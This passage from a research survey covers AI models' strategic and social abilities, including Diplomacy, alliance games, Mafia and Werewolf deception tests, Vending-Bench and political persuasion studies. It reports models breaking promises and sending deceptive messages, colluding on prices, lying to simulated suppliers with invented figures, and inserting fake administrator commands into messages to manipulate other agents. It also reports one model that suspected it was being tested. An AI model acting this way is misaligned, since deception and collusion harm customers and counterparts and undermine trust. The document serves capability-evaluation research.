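Those good relations may have weakened o3's play. When Duffy and colleagues banned all communication, its lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could be chance, to 3.1. They suspect that o3 had been less likely to take territory from players it was on good terms with. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier OpenAI model, o1, which ended up with much less territory when negotiation was allowed. Both models planned well, but their planning helped them less when they also had to communicate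 with other players.

There is a good deal of evidence that models break their word in Diplomacy. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reported that the most successful models in its tournament learned to lie and betray. Duffy and colleagues tracked four models and found that they broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. They most often broke promises to support another player's unit, about two thirds to three quarters of the time.

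Some of these broken promises were mistakes. The same models had trouble writing valid orders, especially support orders, and the count includes any failure to act as a broken promise. A model that meant to help Austria but wrote the order wrongly is counted the same as one that decided to betray it.

### An alliance game against people

A newer game gives a better comparison with humans. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simplified the board game Risk so that success would depend less on working out moves and more on dealing with other players. Four players share a map of 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of capturing two particular regions. They see only their own territories and those next to them. On each turn, a player may attack, send troops to help an opponent, and open one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can lie, and nothing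 enforces their agreements.

Forty students and staff at Berkeley played 82 games, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then had AI models play other models from the same 82 starting positions, and compared the human players with a mixed group of six models and with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest.

| | Humans | Mixed group of models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
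| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives 73.5% as the share of human negotiations that ended in a deal.)

Gemini did about as well as the humans, who did much better than the average model. The humans haggled more and hardly ever promised anyone troops, while Gemini agreed to nearly everything and kept more of its agreements. But judging by its private reasoning, Gemini sent a deceptive message in 31% of its negotiations.

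Negotiating helped models win this game. When O'Neill and colleagues stopped one model from negotiating while its opponents carried on, its chance of winning fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. Telling a model to make more self-serving proposals raised its win rate to 30.9%, and telling it to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. The models could therefore already play more aggressively than they did by default.

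Gemini's result is the best evidence in this section that a general-purpose model can manage alliances as well as a person. But it won its games against other models, and the people it matched were playing their first few games. An experienced Diplomacy player might have beaten all of these models and people.

A June 2026 test, *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), found less skill at making deals. Fifteen models fought one-on-one battles in which they could propose ceasefires and issue ultimatums. They sent many messages but almost never reached an agreement. However, refusing a ceasefire is often sensible when only one side can win, and with two players there is no third party to form a coalition with.

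### Collusion in simulated markets

Firms can also cooperate without discussing it, and AI agents that set prices have done so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The agents could see past prices but couldn't talk to each other, and their instructions didn't tell them to cooperate. They still soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly affected how far above that level the prices were.

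This requires much less social skill than an alliance in Diplomacy, because an agent only has to see that cutting its price would invite its rival to do the same. The result shows that agents can end up working together against a third party, here the customers, with no agreement for anyone to discover. But the rivals were also AI agents, so it doesn't show that a model could form a cartel with human managers, who might be more suspicious or more tempted to cheat.

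### Liars and lie detectors

Tests of deception often use hidden-role games such as Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares models with people in games of Mafia. Each game has ten players, including two mafia who know each other's role. During the day, everyone talks for two and a half minutes and then votes to eliminate one player. At night, the mafia choose someone to kill. The mafia win if they make up half of the surviving players, so they have to avoid suspicion for several rounds.

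GPT-4o played all ten roles in 35 games of Mafia. Kao and colleagues then gave GPT-4 Turbo the transcripts, along with transcripts of 28 games that people had played online, and asked it to name the two mafia in each game. It named at least one correctly in 52% of the GPT-4o games and 59% of the human games, and the researchers concluded that the models were better than people at deceiving.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The human games had slightly fewer players on average, so random guesses would have been right 40% of the time, compared with 38% in the others. Adjusting for this leaves a gap of about four points, which could easily be chance with so few games. The people also wrote only six words per message, compared with 110 for GPT-4o, so the detector had very different material to work with. Kao and colleagues used a language model as the detector, so they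 didn't test whether a person would have been fooled.

Lying well and detecting lies are separate skills, and early studies found models much worse at detecting lies. *WOLF* (2025), which introduces a test based on the game Werewolf, reviews several of these studies. In a game called The Traitors, models lied but were easily deceived themselves. In another study, models often planned to deceive but rarely noticed that others were doing the same. GPT-4 could play its part in Among Us but was poor at spotting lies.

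When every player in a game of Werewolf is a model, the werewolves may win often because they lie well or because the villagers are bad at spotting lies. To tell which, researchers need a fixed standard on one side, such as human villagers whose usual success rate is known.

Current leaderboards don't fully isolate a model's skill at deceiving or at detecting deception. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's public Werewolf ranking, in which models play both liars and detectors. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places in January. Kelly credits them with noticing when a player's votes contradict that player's public claims, which is a detection skill, but the ranking combines the two roles into one score. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* improves on this by rating seven models separately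 by role, though a werewolf's rating still depends on how easily the other models are fooled.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a study of the game Among Us in which models mostly equivocated instead of lying outright. For example, a player who killed someone in the reactor room might say truthfully that they had been near the cafeteria earlier. A detector that looks only for false statements would miss such statements, as would most of the deception benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed.

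Models can also be gullible in ways that people aren't. In one Diplomacy experiment, Duffy and colleagues told a model that it could insert fake administrator commands into its messages to make other players obey. This improved relations with the target, a small model called Mistral-Small, in 31% of attempts, while ordinary lies did so in 11%. The cheating entry in the MIT competition exploited the same weakness. OpenAI's email tests of its Astra agents showed that newer models resist such tricks far better, at least in some settings. But a model that ignores suspicious commands may still believe a friendly colleague who tells it a plausible lie.

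The older models were probably better at lying than at detecting lies, though part of the difference is just that they lied readily. Neither the Werewolf rankings nor the email tests establish whether the same is true of the models of late 2026.

### Knowing what others believe

All three abilities depend on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A classic test is to predict where a child will look for a toy that her brother has moved without her knowledge. The correct answer is where she left it, because she still believes it's there. Language models can often answer such questions correctly, but they don't necessarily use the answers when deciding what to do.

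*SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) tested whether models can tell what people know, predict what they will do and judge whether their behaviour is reasonable. In one very short story, a shopper picks up a sealed tube of mouldy crisps and walks to the till. Separate questions ask whether she knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the problem, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. GPT-4o was right about what people knew 95.6% of the time, but it predicted their actions correctly only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. It scored 15.3% on whether the behaviour was reasonable, tending to judge people as if they had all the information in the story.

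Reminding GPT-4o of its first answer and having it reason about the person's state of mind raised the other two scores to over 93%. So it could draw the right conclusion from information it already had, but it often didn't do so without this prompting, which nobody provides in a negotiation or a con.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. Zhu and colleagues gave their negotiators one tool that tracks what the other side seems to want and another that plans the next move. If a model already does both unaided, the tools should add little. They made no detectable difference to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4, but Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 80% to 90% of the possible gains, and several weaker models also improved. This suggests that the gap between inferring what the other side wants and using that information had largely closed in some leading models by early 2026 but not in all of them,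 although the planning tool may account for part of the improvement.

Models can also lose track of simpler facts. In the battles that Ricci ran, about 58% of illegal moves came from mistakes about the state of the game, much of which was hidden from the players. These mistakes were about the map rather than what other players were thinking, but a player who is wrong about where the enemy is will also struggle to work out what the enemy is planning.

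### What developers do with the results

Some developers run these tests themselves, but they don't use them to decide whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic presented Project Deal as research into how AI could change commerce. Google DeepMind comes closer to treating such games as safety tests. Kelly describes Werewolf as a way to study, without the risks of real use, how well a model detects manipulation and deceives others, but the results appear on a public leaderboard alongside those for chess and poker.

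GPT-6 Astra's system card includes no such games among its dangerous capability tests, and none of the three companies' safety frameworks sets a threshold for these abilities. Google's threshold for harmful manipulation comes closest. A high score in a game would be weak evidence that a model had reached that threshold, because most of the games have only shown that a skill works on other models.

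## How well do AI models plan and compete over long periods?

AI models have improved extremely fast at long technical tasks in which nobody works against them, but strategy also involves opponents who react and hide things, and it may take months to find out whether a decision was right. Models have improved at strategy too, at least in simulations, but researchers have seldom tested people on the same tasks, so it's hard to tell how good the models are.

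### Long technical tasks

The time horizon is the usual measure of how well models handle long technical tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself typically works several times faster.

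METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The curve is roughly P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply P falls as t increases. When t equals h, P is one half. If b were 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks.

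In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of that year, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, whereas METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

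The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times, including those for tasks that no human tester completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become 12 or 62.

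Tenfold increases in the time a task takes humans also don't all make it equally harder for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. If anything, this makes recent progress more impressive, since it has all been on longer tasks.

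Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and they have no opponent who adapts. METR describes its earlier tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which tends to involve other people and results that a program can't score. Models did worse on messier tasks. The human completion times come from people who, like new hires, have little background on the project, so an experienced employee might finish a "27-hour" task much faster.

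Some evidence from real workplaces is less favorable to the models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from a general capability index with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated horizons were estimates based on METR's trend, not METR's measurements of the models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

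METR has also begun to test judgment. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Strategy depends heavily on judgment, because a general can't run a program to check whether an attack is a good idea, but neither task involves an opponent.

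### A year of selling snacks

Simulated businesses come closer to testing strategy. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders by email, moves stock into the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

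Suppliers and customers make this much harder. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or advertise one thing and deliver another. Even honest suppliers try to get as much as they can, and a reliable one may go out of business. Customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so a model also has to remember agreements it made months earlier.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in the September rankings, with an average of $15,515. The best score has risen at a nearly constant rate of about $822 a month, but it is still far below the $63,000 or so that the benchmark's designers estimate a good strategy would earn. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices, by haggling or by looking for a better supplier. The test therefore measures negotiation as well as planning.

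There is very little data comparing models with humans on Vending-Bench. A chart for the original version included a human result, but it came from one person. Aigazine reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model from late 2025, had beaten that result. The current version has different rules and harder suppliers, and someone who has run a shop for ten years might do much better or much worse than Astra on it.

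Models often lie to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. After its supplier refused its request for a price of $1.00, it told a second supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied its real costs by about 0.79 and presented the results as the prices of a distributor who had just retired.

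These bluffs work, at least against a simulated supplier that can't call its competitor. But they aren't necessary for a high score, since Astra made more money than any other model in the rankings without ever lying to its suppliers.

Suspicion can also lower a model's score. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, finished only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. Fable recognised the test and remembered details from a paper about it. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt and treated customer complaints as exam questions. It also haggled weakly and missed wholesale discounts by placing small orders. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the public description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies, but it still needed to buy in bulk despite the risk of being cheated.

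It's unclear whether Fable would run a real business this badly. The low score is fair if Fable would be as wary of real suppliers, but the test underestimates its ability if it was cautious only because it thought the business was fake.

### Rival machines

The suppliers in the solo version respond to the model but don't compete with it. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade or start a price war. Each is scored on its own money. In September, Andon Labs ran three new models six times each in the solo version, then against each other in four Arena games.

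| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. It and Grok each earned about a quarter less against rivals than in the solo test, while Opus earned only an eighth less, which was enough to put it slightly ahead of Grok. With so few games, Opus's smaller drop could easily be luck. It would be worth testing whether it is, because a model that earns nearly as much against rivals as it does alone may have a skill that the solo test misses.

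Models in the Arena have also tried to fix prices. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This may have been a clever trick, planned from the start, to take customers from rivals who kept their prices up. Sol may instead have planned to keep to the minimum and changed course when sales were slow. Only its reasoning at the time could distinguish these explanations, because the final balance would be the same either way.

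Opus 5.5, by contrast, considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it every time. An Arena score therefore depends on both what a model can do and what it is willing to do. A safety evaluation would need to measure how much Opus 5.5 could earn if a user told it to fix prices and it agreed.

### Real customers and open-ended goals

Real customers can get bored or play pranks, which simulated customers don't do. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines that the company had installed by that month in the offices of AI and related companies. AI agents chose the stock, suppliers and prices, and customers could make requests on Slack. One early agent, a Claude model in Anthropic's own office, lost money. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. These customers were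 friendly and mostly having fun, so a fraudster would presumably have done more damage.

The AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025, gives several models their own computers and a shared chat, and sets them goals that take weeks. It has no fixed score, but progress on some goals can be measured. The first group of agents raised about $2,000 for charity in a month. A later group had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, and got 23 people to come to a park in San Francisco. No human team attempted the same goals under the same limits, though $2,000 would probably not impress an experienced fundraiser. The models involved are now very old.

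Andon Labs' newer *Make Me a Million-Bench* has the most demanding goal. AIs think up their own businesses, launch them in the real world and compete to make the most profit. In December 2026, eight of the businesses had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. Same Day Funeral Programs had lost the most, $503, on two sales. New businesses run by people often lose money at first too, so it's too early to judge the models by their profits. But the low sales are reminiscent of the campaign chatbots that few voters answered. Even a well-designed website can have no visitors, whereas in Vending-Bench the customers come automatically.

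### Poker and forecasting

Poker players have to act without seeing each other's cards, and avoid revealing their own. If someone bets heavily only with strong cards, the other players soon learn to fold. Players usually measure success as the average amount won per hand over many thousands of hands, because luck dominates any single evening.

Specialised programs passed the best humans at poker years ago. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em over 120,000 hands in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both learned largely by playing against themselves, and neither could talk or do anything except play poker. General-purpose models now play poker in Google DeepMind's Game Arena, which also hosts the Werewolf ranking, but they play only each other. The poker ranking therefore shows which model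 is strongest, but not how any of them compares with human players.

Forecasting tournaments do have a good human comparison. In ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, models and people give probabilities for future events. The score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026, so the superforecasters may have lost their lead by now.

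Forecasting helps with strategy because plans depend on predicting what other people will do. But a forecaster in the tournament doesn't have to change the outcome, and nobody is trying to make the forecast wrong. A minister deciding whether to call an election, by contrast, has to predict how the opposition will respond to the announcement when the opposition wants that prediction to fail.

### Does technical work build strategic ability?

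There is some merit in the argument that separate tests of strategy are unnecessary because long technical tasks already train and measure most of the skills strategy requires. A model writing a program that would take a person 27 hours has to divide up the work, keep track of what it has tried and recover from mistakes. Running a vending machine for a year requires the same skills, and the models that do best at it are those that stay on task. Astra is both exceptionally good at hacking and the top model in the September vending rankings.

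The usual reply is that planning in a fixed environment doesn't require a model of an adversary. A bug doesn't react to the programmer looking for it. The programmer can also try ten fixes, learn within minutes whether each one works, and keep the one that does, whereas a diplomat who tried ten lies on the same ally would lose that ally's trust. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked this way.

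The vending results give the reply some support. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Yet its sibling model, Fable 5.2, came only 12th at running a vending machine, and Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Models with better technical skills aren't always better at running a vending machine, although Fable 5.2's suspicion of the test makes its result hard to interpret.

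A machine can beat an opponent without understanding them. Pluribus beat professional poker players by using a strategy that was hard to exploit whatever they did, without studying their habits. This works in poker because the rules list every possible move. In an office or a parliament, an opponent can do things that no rules list, such as phoning a journalist, so a planner needs some idea of what that particular person is likely to try.

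Poker also gives reason to doubt that strategic ability is inherently hard to train. A bank balance is as easy to check as a software test, and companies could train models on millions of simulated businesses or games. The harder problem is that simulated opponents may be too easy to fool, so a model could become excellent at beating them and still have trouble with suspicious people.

Long technical tasks therefore measure a necessary and probably large part of strategic ability. They show how long a model can keep working towards a goal, but a developer that relied on them alone would have to guess how well the model does when someone is working against it.

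### Progress since 2025

The evidence of progress is very strong for technical tasks. In 20 months, the longest time horizon has risen from about one hour to as much as 27 hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks used to measure this. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the human participants on coding and optimisation.

Strategic ability has also improved, but mostly on measures that compare models with earlier models. The best Grok model now earns over $10,000 on Vending-Bench 2, up from $35 a few versions ago. Some of that improvement very likely carries over to real business, but nobody knows whether a bright teenager or a professional would earn $10,000 on the same test. Poker programs have played professionals, but they are specialised systems from before 2020, and forecasting doesn't involve an opponent. Among tests in which a general-purpose model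 pursues a goal for months against others who respond, only the original Vending-Bench included a human score, which came from one person.

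## Do social and strategic abilities rise along with academic skill?

Social and strategic abilities mostly rise with academic skill from weak models to strong ones. The correlation is much weaker among the leading models, and developers can make a model considerably more persuasive without making it larger.

This question matters partly because social tests cost far more than exams. If one underlying ability drove every score, a company could treat a sharp rise in a model's exam results as a warning that the model had also become better at persuading and outwitting people, and separate social tests would add little. But if the abilities can rise separately, a model could become much better at manipulation while its academic scores hardly changed.

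Researchers look for such an underlying ability by testing for a general capability factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores across many tests. The factor only summarizes the scores, so finding one doesn't prove that a single ability produces them.

### Finding the factor

The calculation starts with a table of scores, with models in rows and tests in columns. Researchers standardise each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum, called the first principal component, gives each model's general capability score. To check a new test, researchers rank the models by this score and by the new test, then calculate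 the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Science exam | Mathematics | Coding | First component | Negotiation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 30 | −2.0 | 35 | 6 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 35 | −0.8 | 50 | 11 |
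| C | 70 | 30 | 55 | +0.6 | 45 | 4 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 60 | +2.3 | 60 | 8 |

The science scores average 60 with a standard deviation of about 16, so D's score of 80 becomes a standardized score of +1.26. The weights are 0.61 for science, 0.53 for mathematics and 0.59 for coding, and the component accounts for 88% of the variation in those three columns. The rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The negotiation ranking differs from the academic one only in swapping B and C, so their correlation is 0.8. For persuasion, the correlation is exactly 0. A company with these four models could use exam results as a rough guide to negotiation but not to persuasion.

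Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Safetywashing* to find out whether supposed safety tests measured anything beyond general capability. Their component, built from 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests, accounted for 71% of the variation. It had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. The mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other at about 0.82.

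They worried that companies could present general progress as safety progress, so they wanted safety tests that correlate only weakly with general capability. Replacing social tests with exams would require a strong correlation between the two. The Arena result is mildly encouraging here, since pleasing people is a social skill of sorts, but voters may simply have preferred correct answers.

### How many dimensions?

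Later analyses have also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), it accounted for almost 70%, and up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the figure is typically 40% to 60% in tests of human intelligence. AI models therefore seem to have less varied profiles than people, at least on the tests that researchers usually give them.

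Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this regularity to combine 41 benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on several of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

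Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the general factor, which accounted for about half the variation in this data. Models that scored high on a second, borderline factor tended to be good at long computer tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't also become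 exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a deep world, a model would become more persuasive by getting better at physics, but in a contingent world this would happen only if its training happened to include something that helped with persuasion.

Progress over time makes social and strategic abilities even harder to separate from academic skill, because newer models are better at nearly everything, whether or not one improvement causes another. Similarly, children with bigger feet read better only because they are older and have had more schooling. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of recent models, all scored on the same 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79% of the variation in scores, and release date explained about half the differences between models on the dominant factor. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, that factor's share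 of the variation common to the tests fell from 75% to 60%, though with so few models the drop could be chance.

Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark from the other 11. For the four benchmarks that stand in for paid work, a single overall score explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, but this advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

However, hardly any of these tests are social. Epoch AI sorts its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replaced the single index with four skills in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) and got much better predictions. The four skills were abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long computer tasks and old-fashioned question answering. An analysis can't find a social dimension in tests that don't measure one. The *ADELE technical blog* makes the general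 point that researchers need a sufficiently diverse set of tests, and partly blames the lack of one for their disagreements about how many factors there are. (Zhu's data contains one small hint. τ²-Bench, which tests agents in conversation, stood somewhat apart from the other three work benchmarks.)

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the best evidence on a social ability. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person, to estimate the effect of each separately.

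| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute, all models | 1.6 |
| The same, only models with identical later training | 1.8 |
| The same, only models with their developers' own later training | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
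| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The first three rows measure scale, the amount of computing power used in a model's initial training on text. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the same further training, the bigger ones were more persuasive, as we would expect if there were a general factor. But the association nearly vanished among models that companies had given further training in their own ways. The newer GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, both of which probably used several times as much compute.

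The two versions of GPT-4o are about equal in scale but differ in post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a company would need roughly 160 times as much compute to get the same 3.5 points from scale. The share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer version, so its extra persuasiveness didn't come from a better command of the facts.

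Across the experiments, models were most persuasive when they made the most checkable claims, true or not. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Telling a model to make things up didn't help. Appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out their experiences before arguing, may sound more socially skilled, but models told to do either were less persuasive than when simply told to be as persuasive as they could.

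This may explain why persuasion rises with general capability. Producing many relevant claims about rail fares or hospital funding draws on the same broad knowledge that exams test. Hackenburg and colleagues later ran a contest between models and expert persuaders, and found that the models lost their lead over champion debaters when made to write as slowly and briefly as people. An ability that depends less on supplying information, such as noticing that a colleague is nervous, might be more weakly linked to exam scores.

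### Small models trained to persuade

The most worrying result for anyone relying on academic scores concerns Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Choosing among its replies raised its effect on political beliefs from about 6 points to 9. That was at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used about 50 times as much training compute. Hackenburg concludes in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that "very small, widely-available models can be fine-tuned" to match huge commercial ones.

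The small model had help choosing its replies, though. It wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Fine-tuning the open models on successful conversations made no significant difference. So the experiment shows that a weak model can be very persuasive when a well-trained model selects its replies, but not that the weak model learned to persuade.

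Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a version of the same small Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing to write persuasive text. They then trained it on persuasive arguments. Among 835 Americans who read texts on ten disputed issues, this second stage increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained version, a small to moderate effect. A third stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, produced no further increase. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than a neutral text.

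None of the three planned comparisons tested the tiny model and GPT-4 against each other, so they don't show that the tiny model was more persuasive. GPT-4's failure is also odd, because other experiments have often found such models persuasive, and it may be due more to these short written texts than to the model. Still, Dalmiere and colleagues improved persuasion with training that targeted it, and that training wasn't designed to improve the model's science or mathematics.

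A low general score therefore gives little reassurance about a model trained to persuade. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its own index despite being very capable in their field. In practice, the risk comes mostly from people who adapt freely available models, since a company knows how it has trained its own.

### The order of the leading models

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI tested how well models persuade in conversations on nine controversial topics. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a model's general capability and how often it succeeded. One would expect this in a group that includes both weak and strong models. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know whether it is more persuasive than the other leading ones, which is a harder question.

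Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments on seven leading models of 2025, with 19,145 participants. In the second experiment, chatbots argued against each participant's existing view on the minimum wage or on college fees for illegal immigrants. The table gives the percentage of participants they persuaded, compared with a control group. The plain prompt contained only an instruction to persuade, while the information prompt contained an instruction to use facts and evidence.

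| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues describe the order of persuasiveness as stable, and it held up quite well across the two issues, but it doesn't match the academic rankings very closely. Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam when xAI released it, about double the score of OpenAI's o3 a few months earlier, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models overall.

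The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt, which had worked best in the *Science* experiments. The margins of error are several points, but the same model's results differed by nine points between two prompts, more than the gap between the best and worst models. You can't tell from an exam score which instructions will make a model most persuasive, and a test that used only the information prompt would have badly underestimated GPT-5's persuasiveness.

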